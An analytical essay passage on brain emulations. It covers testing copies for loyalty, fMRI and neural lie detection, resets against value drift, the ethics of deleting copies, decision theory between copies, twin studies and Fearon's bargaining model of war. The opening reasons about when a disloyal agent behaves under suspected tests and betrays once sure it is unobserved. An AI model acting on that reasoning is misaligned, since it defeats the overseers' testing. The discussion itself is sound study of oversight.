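Tests would deter a disloyal negotiator least when it has the most to gain from betrayal. Suppose it believes that 20 out of every 21 apparent chances to betray B are fakes. If a real betrayal would gain it 10 and a failed test would lose it 1, its expected gain from betrayal is 10/21 and its expected loss is 20/21, so it will behave. But if the prize is worth more than 20 times the penalty, it will take the risk. Proof that it was in the real world would remove the deterrent altogether.

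### Why tests on copies overlap

The calculation of 1 percent assumed that the twenty tests were independent, but tests on copies of one saved state are not. If the emulator is deterministic and the examiners give twenty fresh copies the same inputs, all twenty will do the same thing, and B will learn no more than it learned from the first. Oesterheld expects the choices of recent copies to be strongly correlated, so small changes to the inputs may not help much.

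This can make a very large difference. Suppose that one disloyal mind in five always gives in to the bribe in B's test and the other four never do, perhaps because they want something other than computing capacity. The first test still catches a disloyal mind with probability 0.2. But if one copy refuses the bribe, all the others will too. The first refusal therefore lowers the chance of disloyalty from 50 percent to 44 percent, and testing more copies doesn't lower it further.

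B can reduce the overlap by varying the temptation. A copy that turns down money might still give in to fear for a friend or an appeal to principle. But varying the temptation would not help against a code phrase, because every copy remembers it.

The overlap does help in one way, because if A puts another fresh copy of the tested state to work, B has already examined the mind that will do the job.

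### Watching the brain at work

Examiners who could see what the negotiator was thinking wouldn't need to trick it. Neuroscientists have tried to detect lies in living people with functional MRI, which uses blood flow to infer which parts of the brain are active. In *Detecting Deception Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2005), F. Andrew Kozel and colleagues asked volunteers to take either a ring or a watch and then deny having taken either. The researchers used the scans to identify the false denial correctly for 28 of 31 people, but they already knew that each person had lied about one of the two objects. In *Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime* (2009), Kozel's group also scanned people who had done nothing. The method flagged all the guilty participants but cleared only a third of the innocent ones.

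People can also learn to beat the scanner. In *Lying in the Scanner* (2011), Giorgio Ganis and colleagues showed volunteers a series of dates and had them deny that their own birthday meant anything to them. The scans identified every liar. The researchers then taught volunteers to secretly move a finger or toe slightly whenever certain irrelevant dates appeared. This gave those dates a meaning too, and accuracy fell to 33 percent.

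Other researchers have tried to read the content of thoughts. In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain* (2007), John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues scanned people's brains while they privately decided whether to add or subtract two numbers they had not yet seen. The researchers could identify the choice from the scans with up to 71 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is one of the few experiments on intentions themselves, but the participants chose between only two intentions, which the experimenters had specified beforehand.

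Language decoders have a much wider range. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Jerry Tang and colleagues trained a decoder for each participant on 16 hours of that person's brain scans. The decoder could roughly paraphrase a story the person was hearing or silently imagining. It did barely better than chance on anyone else's brain, and people could block it by counting or thinking of animals. In *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2025), Tang and Alexander Huth adapted a decoder to a new person with about an hour of scans.

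Implanted electrodes give a clearer signal. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded, with up to 74 percent accuracy, sentences that four people with severe paralysis imagined saying. The implants also picked up some numbers that participants counted silently, though they had not been told to say them inwardly. A negotiator that rehearsed a betrayal in words might give itself away like this, but someone can intend to cheat without putting the intention into words.

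Full access to an emulated brain would remove many of the limits on these experiments. Each point in an MRI image averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the blood flow it measures lags seconds behind their activity. An emulation's operator could record every neuron at every step of the program. A hidden finger movement would show up as a command to the muscles. The examiners could rewind the negotiator to the moment before it answered, change one word of the question and compare the results. They could also train a decoder on thousands of fresh copies, whose brains would be identical to the one they wanted to read.

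But a complete recording still needs an interpretation, and Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that engineers could make an emulation without having one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a chip from early home computers, as it ran video games. They could record all of its roughly 3,500 transistors and disable any one of them. Some transistors seemed essential only to Donkey Kong, but they performed basic operations that weren't specific to that game. Engineers already understood the chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could tell that the methods hadn't revealed how it worked. Nobody understands the brain well enough to check an interpretation that way.

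Examiners might not need an explanation if they could train a detector on examples. They could tell some copies to lie and others to tell the truth, record both groups and let software learn the difference. But a copy told to lie is following instructions, so the detector might learn to recognise obedience, or the effort of making something up. To train a detector for treason, the examiners would need recordings of copies that had really committed it, and they have none if the negotiator has passed every staged test. If the negotiator has never considered betrayal, there may not yet be any plan to detect.

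Hanson expects emulations to read each other's minds by matching brain states. This could avoid some of this difficulty, because the reader would presumably understand the other's thought much as it understands its own. It should work best between copies of one person, whose brains still correspond almost cell for cell, and less well between strangers. But it would reach only the surface of the mind, so it could easily miss a plan that the other emulation wasn't thinking about at the time. Hanson also expects emulations to allow mind reading within their teams but manipulate their expressions to hide from outsiders, and A and B, as rivals, would probably be outsiders to each other.

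### When values change after the test

What B learns from these methods applies to the saved state it examined, and a copy's values may drift once it starts work. Hanson expected in 1994 that people's values could drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Some drift might suit B, since he predicts in *The Age of Em* that older emulations would lie less, commit fewer crimes and be more trusting. But B can't count on such changes, and a negotiator who spends every day among A's hackers may come to share their view of B.

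If the negotiator has a one in a thousand chance of turning disloyal on any subjective day, the chance that it does so within 250 working days is about 22 percent. Resetting it each morning to the tested state would give a disloyal copy only until evening to do harm, instead of months, and the next copy would start out loyal. The chance that some copy turns disloyal during the year would stay the same.

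Shulman's remedy of frequent resets works only if the danger comes from slow change. If an enemy finds an argument that wins over the negotiator within an hour, the same argument will work again the next day, because the reset erases anything the negotiator might have learned from being fooled. The argument will also work on any number of copies at once.

The loss of learning is also a drawback in ordinary work. Hanson calls a copy a "spur" if it starts at the beginning of a workday and ends or retires by its close. He estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from their tasks. That may be acceptable for an hour-long job, but a negotiator has to remember what the other side said yesterday. A could supply notes each morning, but if the negotiator needed an hour of a ten-hour day to read them, A would lose a tenth of the negotiator's working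 time. Whoever wrote the notes could also mislead the negotiator.

Shulman suggests saving a new state once an emulation has learned what a task requires, and making further copies from that state. The old test results wouldn't cover the new state, so B would have to test again. Twenty tests of one subjective day each would take four days on hardware that can run one emulation at a time, or about five hours on twenty times as much hardware. B could do this once a month. If A saved a new state every subjective day, each subjective day of work would need twenty subjective days of testing.

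### The objection to testing and ending copies

These methods experiment on copies that may be people. Some copies would spend their whole existence under interrogation or in a fake emergency before testers deleted them. Whether this harms them depends partly on whether emulations are conscious, which philosophers dispute. Some hold that only biological systems can be conscious, while others think any system with the right causal organisation would be. Anders Sandberg, in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), recommends assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. By that standard, it would be cruel to trick a copy into believing its children had been kidnapped.

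Examiners could do much worse, such as torturing a copy or altering its brain to mimic a drug that makes people talk more freely. Shulman expected most alterations meant to raise productivity to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill.

How much a person loses when one copy is ended is a separate question, because other copies of the same person carry on. Hanson's 1994 essay compares it to forgetting a party after drinking too much, because the person loses only the experiences since the last copy. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes Hanson's later view that deleting a copy a few hours old would usually be "a rather small loss", and responds, "Really?" Philosophers are divided on a related case, in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. In a 2009 survey cited by Shulman, more than a third of philosophers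 accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies. But that duplicate remembers everything up to the destruction, whereas nobody inherits a copy's memories of the day when a reset ends it in the evening.

Consent would partly answer the objection. The negotiator could agree, before A saved its state, that its copies should end each evening, and every fresh copy would wake up still agreeing. But a copy might change its mind by evening, and the purpose of a reset is to undo such changes. It also matters who would volunteer. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex essay on *The Age of Em*, raises the concern that an emulation economy could ignore the moral horror of 99 percent of people by copying the 1 percent who don't object.

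Laws might forbid these practices. *3. Uploading*, an essay on the ethics of digital minds, argues that societies should either ban uploading or give uploads rights as close as possible to human rights, with all copies of a person sharing one set. Interrogating a copy and then deleting it would be hard to reconcile with such rights, so B might have to judge A's negotiator on much less evidence. Pausing and storing the copies after testing would be milder, but someone would have to decide when, if ever, to restart them.

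## Deciding how to treat a copy of oneself

An emulation might hope to skip most of this testing if the other side is a copy of itself. That could happen often if, as Hanson predicts, most wages go to about a thousand clans, because A and B may then hire negotiators from the same clan, or even start them from the same saved state. Each negotiator would have to decide whether sharing memories and habits with the other is a good reason to deal honestly.

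An emulation could have three reasons to cooperate with its copy. It may expect the copy to make the same choice it does, care what happens to the copy, or know the copy's character from knowing its own. None of these reasons follows from the others, though they are easy to confuse because they all seem to come with being the same person.

Two copies of a selfish man would act alike without caring about each other. If both want the last free block of chips, they try to claim it at the same moment, and neither minds if the other has to stop running. Their similarity makes the conflict worse, since two strangers might have wanted different things. A person can also care about someone who acts differently, as when a father loves a daughter who never does what he would do. And a shopkeeper may know that a rival is honest without wishing the rival well or doing business the same way.

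Copies can behave alike even if they don't know their own character. A negotiator that has never been offered a large bribe may not know whether it would accept one, but still be sure that a fresh copy given the same offer would make the same choice.

Knowing the copy's character gives a selfish negotiator no reason to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. If the negotiator is certain that the copy will cooperate, it gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. The knowledge helps a negotiator that would rather cooperate as long as the other does, because it no longer has to fear betrayal. The knowledge can also hurt a negotiator that once cheated and got away with it, because it knows that its copy remembers this too.

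### Treating one's own choice as evidence

Suppose the negotiator cares only about its own payoff and thinks the copy will match its choice with probability p, whichever choice that is. If it cooperates, it gets 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it expects 3p. If it defects, it gets 1 with probability p and 5 otherwise, so it expects 5 − 4p. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3p > 5 − 4p, so p must exceed 5/7, or about 71 percent. At 90 percent, the negotiator expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. At 60 percent, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting.

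Evidential decision theorists reason this way. They judge an option by what they would expect to happen if they learned they had taken it, so they count their own choice as evidence about what the copy will choose.

A negotiator that can predict its copy may still do better by defecting. If the negotiator is 90 percent sure that the copy will defect, and its own choice doesn't change that estimate, it expects a payoff of 0.3 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

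Copies can differ and still be likely to make the same choice, as long as the differences don't affect how they reason about it. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), gives examples of differences that should hardly matter, such as one copy having forgotten a childhood memory or reading its instructions in a different typeface.

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, extended the argument from similar people to rational ones. Two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the country will both get 39 if they divide 507 by 13, though neither influences the other. If the prisoner's dilemma also has one rational answer, all perfectly rational players will reach it, and each would prefer that answer to be cooperation. Hofstadter called this way of thinking superrationality.

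Douglas Hofstadter tested this idea in 1983 by writing to twenty friends. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice counted against all nineteen others. The payoffs were the ones used here, in dollars, so each friend would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while six cooperated and earned $15 each. One of the cooperators had decided by flipping a coin. Robert Axelrod, whose own research favoured cooperation in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single one. Another friend, Scott Buresh, assumed that the others thought as he did. He felt drawn to cooperate about a third of the time, so he guessed that a third of them would cooperate, and he defected because that paid best against such a group.

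The friends were much less alike than copies would be. With a split of fourteen to six, two players picked at random make the same choice about 56 percent of the time. That is below 71 percent, so even an evidential theorist who foresaw the split would have defected.

### Why a causal theorist still defects

Causal decision theorists judge an option only by what it would cause. If the two copies choose in separate rooms, neither can affect what the other does, so the usual argument for defecting still applies. Each copy does better by defecting, whichever choice the other makes. A causal theorist can accept that the other copy is certain to make the same choice and still defect, because defecting would not change what the other copy does.

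*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) showed that philosophers were already having this dispute about another puzzle. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take a thousand dollars from a transparent box. They also get an opaque box, which holds a million if a predictor foresaw that they would decline the thousand, and is otherwise empty. Lewis put two prisoners in a similar position. Each may take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if the other declines theirs. Each prisoner's choice therefore serves as a prediction of the other's. Lewis thought the best way to predict someone would be to watch a replica in the same predicament, and he allowed that the replica might be "a pattern of bits in a computer".

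He also showed how unreliable the replica could be. If r is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, an evidential theorist declines the thousand when the chance of a match exceeds (1 + r)/2. With these prizes, r is 0.001 and the threshold is 50.05 percent, much lower than 71 percent because the million is so large compared with the thousand. Lewis himself would take the thousand however alike the prisoners were, since it would leave him a thousand dollars better off whatever the other prisoner did.

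An evidential theorist can reply that two copies who reason evidentially get 3 each, while two who reason causally, as Lewis does, get 1 each. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that those who take both boxes never had a choice about whether the million was there. Likewise, a causal negotiator whose copy was going to defect could only choose between 0 and 1. Leslie (1991) drew the opposite conclusion from similar premises. He imagined a universe with two matching halves, in which a man who wants a bird dead in the other half need only throw a stone in his own. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as true causation for getting things done.

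However, correlation can be a bad guide. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a study in which 90 percent of people who chew gum die young of throat abscesses, compared with 10 percent of those who don't. A gene causes both the abscesses and the desire to chew. Among carriers of the gene, 89 percent of chewers die, compared with 99 percent of the others. Gum protects people, so avoiding it because of the correlation would be a mistake.

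Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) is meant to give the right answer in both cases. Its followers choose as if they were setting the result of their decision calculation everywhere it runs. They cooperate with a copy because it performs the same calculation. They also chew the gum, since the gene doesn't perform that calculation. The theory suits fresh copies better than any two humans because fresh copies run the same program.

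No experiment could settle the dispute, because if a negotiator cooperates with its copy and gets 3, both sides will have predicted that result and will still disagree about what it would have got by defecting. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent of professional philosophers would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20 percent would take only one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

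According to Oesterheld, the game theorist Ken Binmore holds that nobody could stage a prisoner's dilemma between copies. He argues roughly that if two players are certain to choose alike, the outcomes in which only one defects are impossible, and without them the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. If the players are free to choose differently, neither can assume that the other will make the same choice. But an operator could give two deterministic copies identical inputs, and each would still have to decide what to do, whatever the game is called. With near-copies that choose alike 90 percent of the time, all four outcomes remain possible, and an evidential decision theorist would still cooperate.

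### One emulation copied 19 times

Oesterheld suggests making 19 copies of one emulation and having all 20 play what he calls a donation game. In the version he adapted from Hofstadter, a player who cooperates gives $2 to each of the others, and a player who defects gets $5. Each player gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect, while a lone defector gets $43.

If each of the other copies matches the player's choice with probability p, the player expects 38p from cooperating and 5 + 38(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating is better when p exceeds 43/76, or about 57 percent. Lewis's formula gives the same threshold when r is 5/38. With a thousand players, the threshold would be just above 50 percent, so members of a large clan could cooperate on this basis even if they had diverged considerably.

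A causal theorist would defect in this game but would wish they had committed to cooperating before they were copied. Oesterheld imagines a powerful being that tells a person one morning that it will copy them that night for a game the next day, and leaves them a book on self-hypnosis. Because the copies don't exist yet, the person can make all twenty players cooperate by using the book to change how they will decide. An emulation could do the same just before its operator saved its state. Remembering a promise to cooperate wouldn't be enough, because each copy could still gain $5 by breaking it. The commitment also wouldn't bind any copies made earlier.

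Learning the other players' choices also removes the evidential reason to cooperate. In one of Oesterheld's stories, a postal worker with an excellent record of predictions tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice is then hardly evidence of what the others will do, so defecting looks better, as it would even if the postal worker had said that everyone else would cooperate. The same could happen with two copies running at different speeds if the slower one saw what the faster one had chosen.

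Human players respond to such information in a similar way. Oesterheld reports an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which people defected 97 percent of the time when told the other player had defected and 84 percent when told the other had cooperated, but only 63 percent when told nothing. Some of the uninformed players may have been treating their own choice as evidence of the other player's, though the usual explanation is that they were irrational.

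Oesterheld expects emulations to take this kind of reasoning more seriously than humans do, but doubts it will matter much in practice. His main doubts come from considering people on Earth, who rarely face a one-off dilemma against somebody they know to be very like them. They usually meet again and can reward or punish each other. In repeated games, a simple strategy such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move, can sustain cooperation without any theory about copies. Emulations that work together every day could rely on it too. They might also have a built-in tendency to cooperate with anyone very similar to themselves.

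He has two further doubts, which seem weaker for emulations. The first is that Earth has too few people for slight correlations between their choices to add up to much. A clan may also be small, but its members' choices could be strongly correlated. The second is that evolution doesn't seem to have made humans reason this way, although it would sometimes have benefited them. Emulations of humans would start with the same habits, but those habits could change. Oesterheld describes a planet where near-copies appear in proportion to their winnings in such games, so those who cooperate with their own kind multiply. An economy that mostly copied its most successful workers would be somewhat like that planet if success depended on cooperation between copies.

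### Caring about the copy

These disputes don't matter if the negotiator cares enough about its copy. Suppose the payoffs are hours of computing time, and the negotiator values an hour for the copy w times as much as an hour for itself. If w is 0, it is purely selfish, and if w is 1, it values both equally.

If the copy cooperates, the negotiator values cooperating at 3 + 3w and defecting at 5, so cooperating is better when w is above 2/3. If the copy defects, the negotiator values cooperating at 5w and defecting at 1 + w, so cooperating is better when w is above 1/4. A negotiator with a w above 2/3 therefore does better by cooperating whatever the copy does, and both kinds of decision theorist would agree.

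When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, a causal theorist would want to do the opposite of whatever the copy does, which is very hard for fresh copies. Two copies with a w of 1/2 could each use their own random numbers to cooperate with the equilibrium probability of two-thirds. They would average about 2.6 hours each, compared with 3 if both cooperated.

For an evidential theorist, even slight concern reduces how similar the copy has to be. The chance of a match must exceed 5(1 − w)/(7 − 3w), which gives these thresholds:

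| Weight on the copy's payoff (w) | Chance of a match needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 52% |

How much an emulation would care about its copy may depend on what it thinks survival is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a surgeon dividing a man's brain and putting each half into a different body. Both people wake up with the man's memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two people, and there is no reason to say that he is one of them rather than the other. Parfit concluded that the man is neither of them but has lost nothing important, because what matters in survival is that someone carries on his memories, intentions and character, and both people do.

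On this view, someone about to make a copy has reason to care about both people who will exist afterwards. They should want the two to cooperate, since joint cooperation gives each person 3, while a one-sided betrayal gives an average of 2.5. After the copying, though, neither person is a future version of the other. In another of Parfit's cases, a machine builds a replica of a man on Mars but leaves the original on Earth with a failing heart. Parfit thought that dying while the replica lived on would be about as good as ordinary survival. An emulation that agreed might care about its copy nearly as much as about itself. One that thought survival meant remaining the same individual might see the copy as just another person and have a w close to zero. Two new copies would at least start with the same view of survival.

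Oesterheld expects competition to favour emulations willing to make short-lived copies of themselves, and thinks they might come to value their clan of copies over the individual, much as some people care more about a species than about any one animal. He gives such predictions little weight. An emulation with these values might make large sacrifices for its clan, but it might also cheat a particular copy if the clan would benefit.

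### How the reasons weaken as copies diverge

The chance of a match can fall very quickly, because it depends on the particular choice and on what each copy knows when making it. Suppose each subjective day apart brings a 1 percent chance that two copies' choices become independent, after which they match only half the time. The chance of a match falls below 71 percent after 84 subjective days, or about 17 calendar days at five times human speed. In the game with twenty players, it would stay above that game's threshold for about 200 subjective days. The 1 percent is an assumption, since nobody has observed two copies diverging.

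Copies in opposed roles may still make the same choice. A's negotiator might consider a rule that everyone cooperates except whoever works for A. Oesterheld discusses a man called Dennis who tries something similar, and points out that the other players have the same reason to exempt themselves. B's negotiator would be just as likely to exempt whoever works for B, and both would defect. As long as their roles mirror each other, the copies can still treat their choices as linked. But if A's negotiator can cheat by delivering faulty chips and B's can cheat only by paying late, they face different temptations and fears, and may choose differently even on the first day.

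Copies might still care about each other after they diverge. Parfit thought that the ties of memory and character came in degrees, so an emulation that shared his view might care a little less about its copy as these ties weakened. But affection doesn't depend only on similarity, and two copies with little left in common might still care for each other as siblings do. They might also become bitter rivals, because both remember the same house and marriage but only one can go back to them.

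Knowledge of a copy's character probably fades most slowly, since a person's honesty and temper often last for decades. A negotiator will know much less about what has happened to its copy since they split, including whether anyone has bribed or altered it. What the copy's character implies also depends on which side it works for. If the copy has always been loyal to its employer and now works for A, B's negotiator should expect it to be loyal to A.

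### Evidence from twins

Identical twins are the closest thing to copies that anyone has studied. Segal (2017) explains in *Twins Reared Together and Apart* that they come from a single fertilised egg that splits within two weeks of conception, and they share all their genes. Fraternal twins share half on average, like other siblings. If identical twins treat each other better than fraternal twins do, then similarity, or something that comes with it, may encourage cooperation.

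Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins, aged about 11 to 83, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. How often a pair cooperated and whether cooperation continued from one round to the next were both associated with the type of twin, in line with the researchers' prediction that closer relatives would cooperate more. They also examined whether similarity in IQ and how close the twins felt to each other could explain the results. But players who meet repeatedly can cooperate out of self-interest, so the study doesn't show whether identical twins expected each other to make the same choice, cared more about each other, or knew each other better.

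Other experiments each bear more directly on a single reason. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, the most relevant to matching, covers children aged 7 to 13 in 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age. It reports that identical twins, answering questions without discussing them, agreed on more answers than either of the other groups. In Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes*, the economist David Cesarini says of his own study of economic behaviour that if you are a fraternal twin, what your twin does "does not predict your behavior at all".

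Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues surveyed 1,443 Spanish twins by telephone for *Altruistic Behavior among Twins* (2017). They asked each twin to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they agreed that they would sacrifice their life to save their twin's. Among same-sex pairs, identical twins averaged 7.91 and fraternal twins 7.44. The difference between women and men was more than twice as large. Identical twins were no more willing than fraternal twins to hit someone who threatened their twin. The twins only said what they would do, but their answers suggest that doubling the share of common genes adds little to concern that is already strong.

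Being alike doesn't prevent rivalry. *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity* describes a game in which twins aged 7 to 9 operated an apparatus together to win marbles. Fraternal twins competed more when they had to take turns winning, but when success always rewarded both, identical twins competed more, over who would use which end of the apparatus. Identical twins tend to grieve somewhat more than fraternal twins for a dead twin, but Segal (2017) has met twins of both kinds who say they loathe each other.

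Fresh copies would probably match more often than identical twins do, because even identical twins have had separate bodies and experiences since before birth. Twins are a poorer guide to how much copies would care about each other, since twins who grew up together have had years to become attached, while fresh copies would remember the same childhood without the other in it.

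## Working out whether a settlement beats a fight

Two groups that share no members and care nothing for each other may still do better by dividing the disputed capacity than by fighting over it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) gave a simple way to find the divisions that both would prefer to fighting. He wrote about states, but the model applies to any two sides that can estimate what they would get from a fight.

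### What each side can expect from a fight

Suppose A would win a war over the 100 units with probability 0.6, and the winner would take everything. Each side would also lose the equivalent of 15 units in hardware, members and time. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 units from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. A should therefore accept any share above 45, and B should accept any division that gives A less than 75. Any share for A between 45 and 75 units is better than war for both sides, and this is the bargaining range.

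The range is as wide as the two costs added together, whatever the odds. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would move to 65–95 but still be 30 units wide. A group that would probably lose a war can therefore still offer a settlement that its rival would prefer to fighting.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the model to AI systems and humans, and assumes that war destroys a fraction of whatever is in dispute. If it destroyed 30 of the 100 units, A could expect 0.6 × 70 = 42 from fighting and B could expect 28, so both would prefer a settlement that gave A between 42 and 72. Fearon counts losses more broadly, relative to how much each side wants the prize. If both groups had half as much use for the capacity, losses of 15 units each would count as 30 each, and the range would widen to 30–90.

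The model assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. If both dislike it, they can find a settlement even when war would destroy nothing. A might accept a guaranteed 50 units instead of a 60 percent chance of all 100, and B might accept a guaranteed 30 instead of its 40 percent chance. They could then settle on any share for A from 50 to 70.

However, emulations might have reason to gamble. Shulman describes an economy in which a small advantage in productivity lets a group expand enormously, while falling behind can push it below subsistence. Having half the capacity might then be worth much less than half as much as having all of it. If any group with fewer than 80 units would go bankrupt, no division could save both groups, and the one with the smaller share would rather risk a war.

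### Why they might fight anyway

Fearon asks what stops two sides from agreeing to a settlement in the bargaining range. He rejects the common answer that states fight because no world government prevents them, because it explains why a state can attack but not why it would turn down a settlement worth more than fighting.

Fearon finds three reasons why rational leaders might fight rather than settle. Each side may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or the sides may be unable to commit credibly to a deal. The thing in dispute may also be impossible to divide, though Fearon finds this less convincing than the other two reasons.

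### How backups narrow the range

A group of emulations that kept saved states in a safe place could restart its dead as soon as it had the hardware. Suppose this cut each side's war losses from 15 units to 2. A could then expect 58 units from fighting and B 38, so the range would shrink to 58–62.

Both sides would still prefer a settlement in that range, but they would have less room for error. When war cost 15 each, they could have split the capacity in half, but with costs of 2, A would rather fight than accept 50. They also have to agree more closely about who would win. With costs of 15, A's estimate of its own chances can exceed B's estimate of them by up to 30 percentage points before the range disappears, but with costs of 2, the limit is 4 points.

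That standard would be hard to meet even with good evidence. Suppose each side simulates the war 100 times, using copies of its own fighters and its best guess at the enemy's, and trusts only its own results. Even if both simulations are accurate, about a quarter of the time chance alone will make A rate its probability of winning more than 4 percentage points higher than B rates it.

The evidence would probably be worse than this. Goldstein points out that AI systems and humans have never fought a war, that such a war might be mainly digital, and that nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of victory. The same is true of emulations. He also worries that AI systems and humans would draw different conclusions from the same data, but that should matter less for emulations, because A and B could give their data to two fresh copies of the same analyst, who would probably reach the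 same estimate.

If only A has backups, the range becomes 58–75. A can then insist on at least 58 units instead of 45, even though it is no better at fighting. A therefore has a reason to tell B about its backups, and B has a reason to look for them.

### A war that kills 90 percent of the winners

Shulman applies this reasoning to an extreme case in which two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first would completely destroy the other but lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. That would be a disaster for individuals who want to go on living, but Shulman argues that for a superorganism that could rebuild with the spoils of war, it would be "no worse than the normal deletion and replacement of everyday affairs".

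Backups explain part of this contrast, whatever the members' values. An individual who has a backup elsewhere, and who regards being restarted from it as survival, doesn't face a 90 percent chance of death either. But if only a tenth of the hardware is left, most of the backups will have to wait in storage, and an individual might fear that the survivors would never restart it. A member of a superorganism wouldn't mind, as long as somebody carried on the group's work.

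Losing hardware would matter even to a superorganism, because deleting an emulation frees its computer for the next copy, while a bomb destroys the computer. A winner left with 10 percent of its former capacity would have to double it about 3.3 times to recover. Shulman thinks an emulation economy might double every few weeks. At three weeks per doubling, recovery would take ten weeks. If hardware took two years to double, recovery would take nearly seven years, and a third power could attack in the meantime. The spoils may also be small, since a strike that completely destroyed the enemy might leave only land, raw materials and any surviving power stations.

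How many memories the attack erases depends on how the superorganism runs its workers. If it restarts them all every morning from a few saved states, it loses at most a day's experience. If its members have spent years learning different jobs, it needs a recent copy of each one outside the target area. At 5 petabytes per emulation and five times human speed, sending a full copy every subjective day would take about 2.3 terabits per second for each member. Sending only the changes would take less, but many groups would probably let their distant backups become outdated.

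In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, Hanson suggests that a group relying on one template to replace all its workers would lose much of its innovation. Copies adapt to the different tasks they are assigned, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind, so the group would give up those adaptations. The superorganism best able to withstand Shulman's war might therefore be less capable than its rivals in peacetime.

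Hanson also doubts that a very large group could keep its members so loyal. Successful organisations tend to enforce shared values in small teams, but much less across a nation. He adds that members can have identical values and still coordinate badly. His evidence comes from humans and other animals, which can't start each day from a tested state, so it counts less against a superorganism that resets its members often.

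An enemy that knew about the backups would try to destroy them as well. Suppose a group counts its permanent destruction as a loss of 300 units, and a war has a 5 percent chance of wiping out every copy. This risk adds 15 units to the expected cost of war. If both A and B face it, the cost rises from 2 units each to 17, and the settlement range widens from 58–62 to 43–77. More archives would reduce the risk only if no single attack, such as one exploiting a flaw in their shared software, could reach them all.

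A superorganism that could tolerate these losses might still prefer a settlement to war. The war Shulman describes would destroy one power entirely and nine-tenths of the other, so the two could avoid great losses by agreeing not to fight. The danger is that the advantage of striking first might leave neither side able to trust the other to wait.

### When A can't tell how strong B is

Now suppose B would win with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. B knows which it is, but A doesn't. A makes a single offer, and B must either accept it or fight. If each side uses up 15 units in a war, a strong B can expect 45 from fighting and a weak B 15.

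A could offer B 45 units, which B would accept whether it was strong or weak, leaving A with 55. Or A could offer 15. A weak B would accept this, leaving A with 85, but a strong B would fight, and A could then expect only 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. If the chance that B is strong is q, the low offer gives A an average of 85(1 − q) + 25q, or 85 − 60q. This is more than 55 whenever q is below 0.5, so A would then choose to risk a war that the higher offer would have avoided.

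| Cost of war to each side | A's share from the safe offer | A's share if a weak B takes the low offer | A's expectation if a strong B fights | A makes the low offer if the chance of a strong B is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55 | 85 | 25 | 50% |
| 5 | 45 | 75 | 35 | 75% |
| 2 | 42 | 72 | 38 | 88% |

When war is less destructive, A takes more risks, and the total damage can rise. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that B is strong. If each side would lose 15 units in a war, A makes the safe offer and nothing is lost. If each side would lose only 5, A makes the low offer, which leads to war 60 percent of the time, and the two sides together lose an average of 6 units. Backups could thus make wars more common by making them less deadly. Fearon proves a similar result for when A is unsure of B's losses from war rather than B's strength. Under fairly general conditions, there is always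 some risk of war if A's own losses would be small enough.

Whether war breaks out depends on something A can't see. *War Is in the Error Term* makes this point about Fearon's theory in general, arguing that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

B can't solve the problem by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would say the same. Fearon shows that if making a claim has no direct consequences for B, and A doesn't choose its demands at random, A will make the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war won't change. To be believed, B would have to do something that a weak group wouldn't dare to do, such as preparing openly for war, but that could start the war B was trying to prevent.

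Fearon's historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and refused to make real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once, partly because it had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region. If the Russians had known this, they might have offered more. But they had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might have stopped working.

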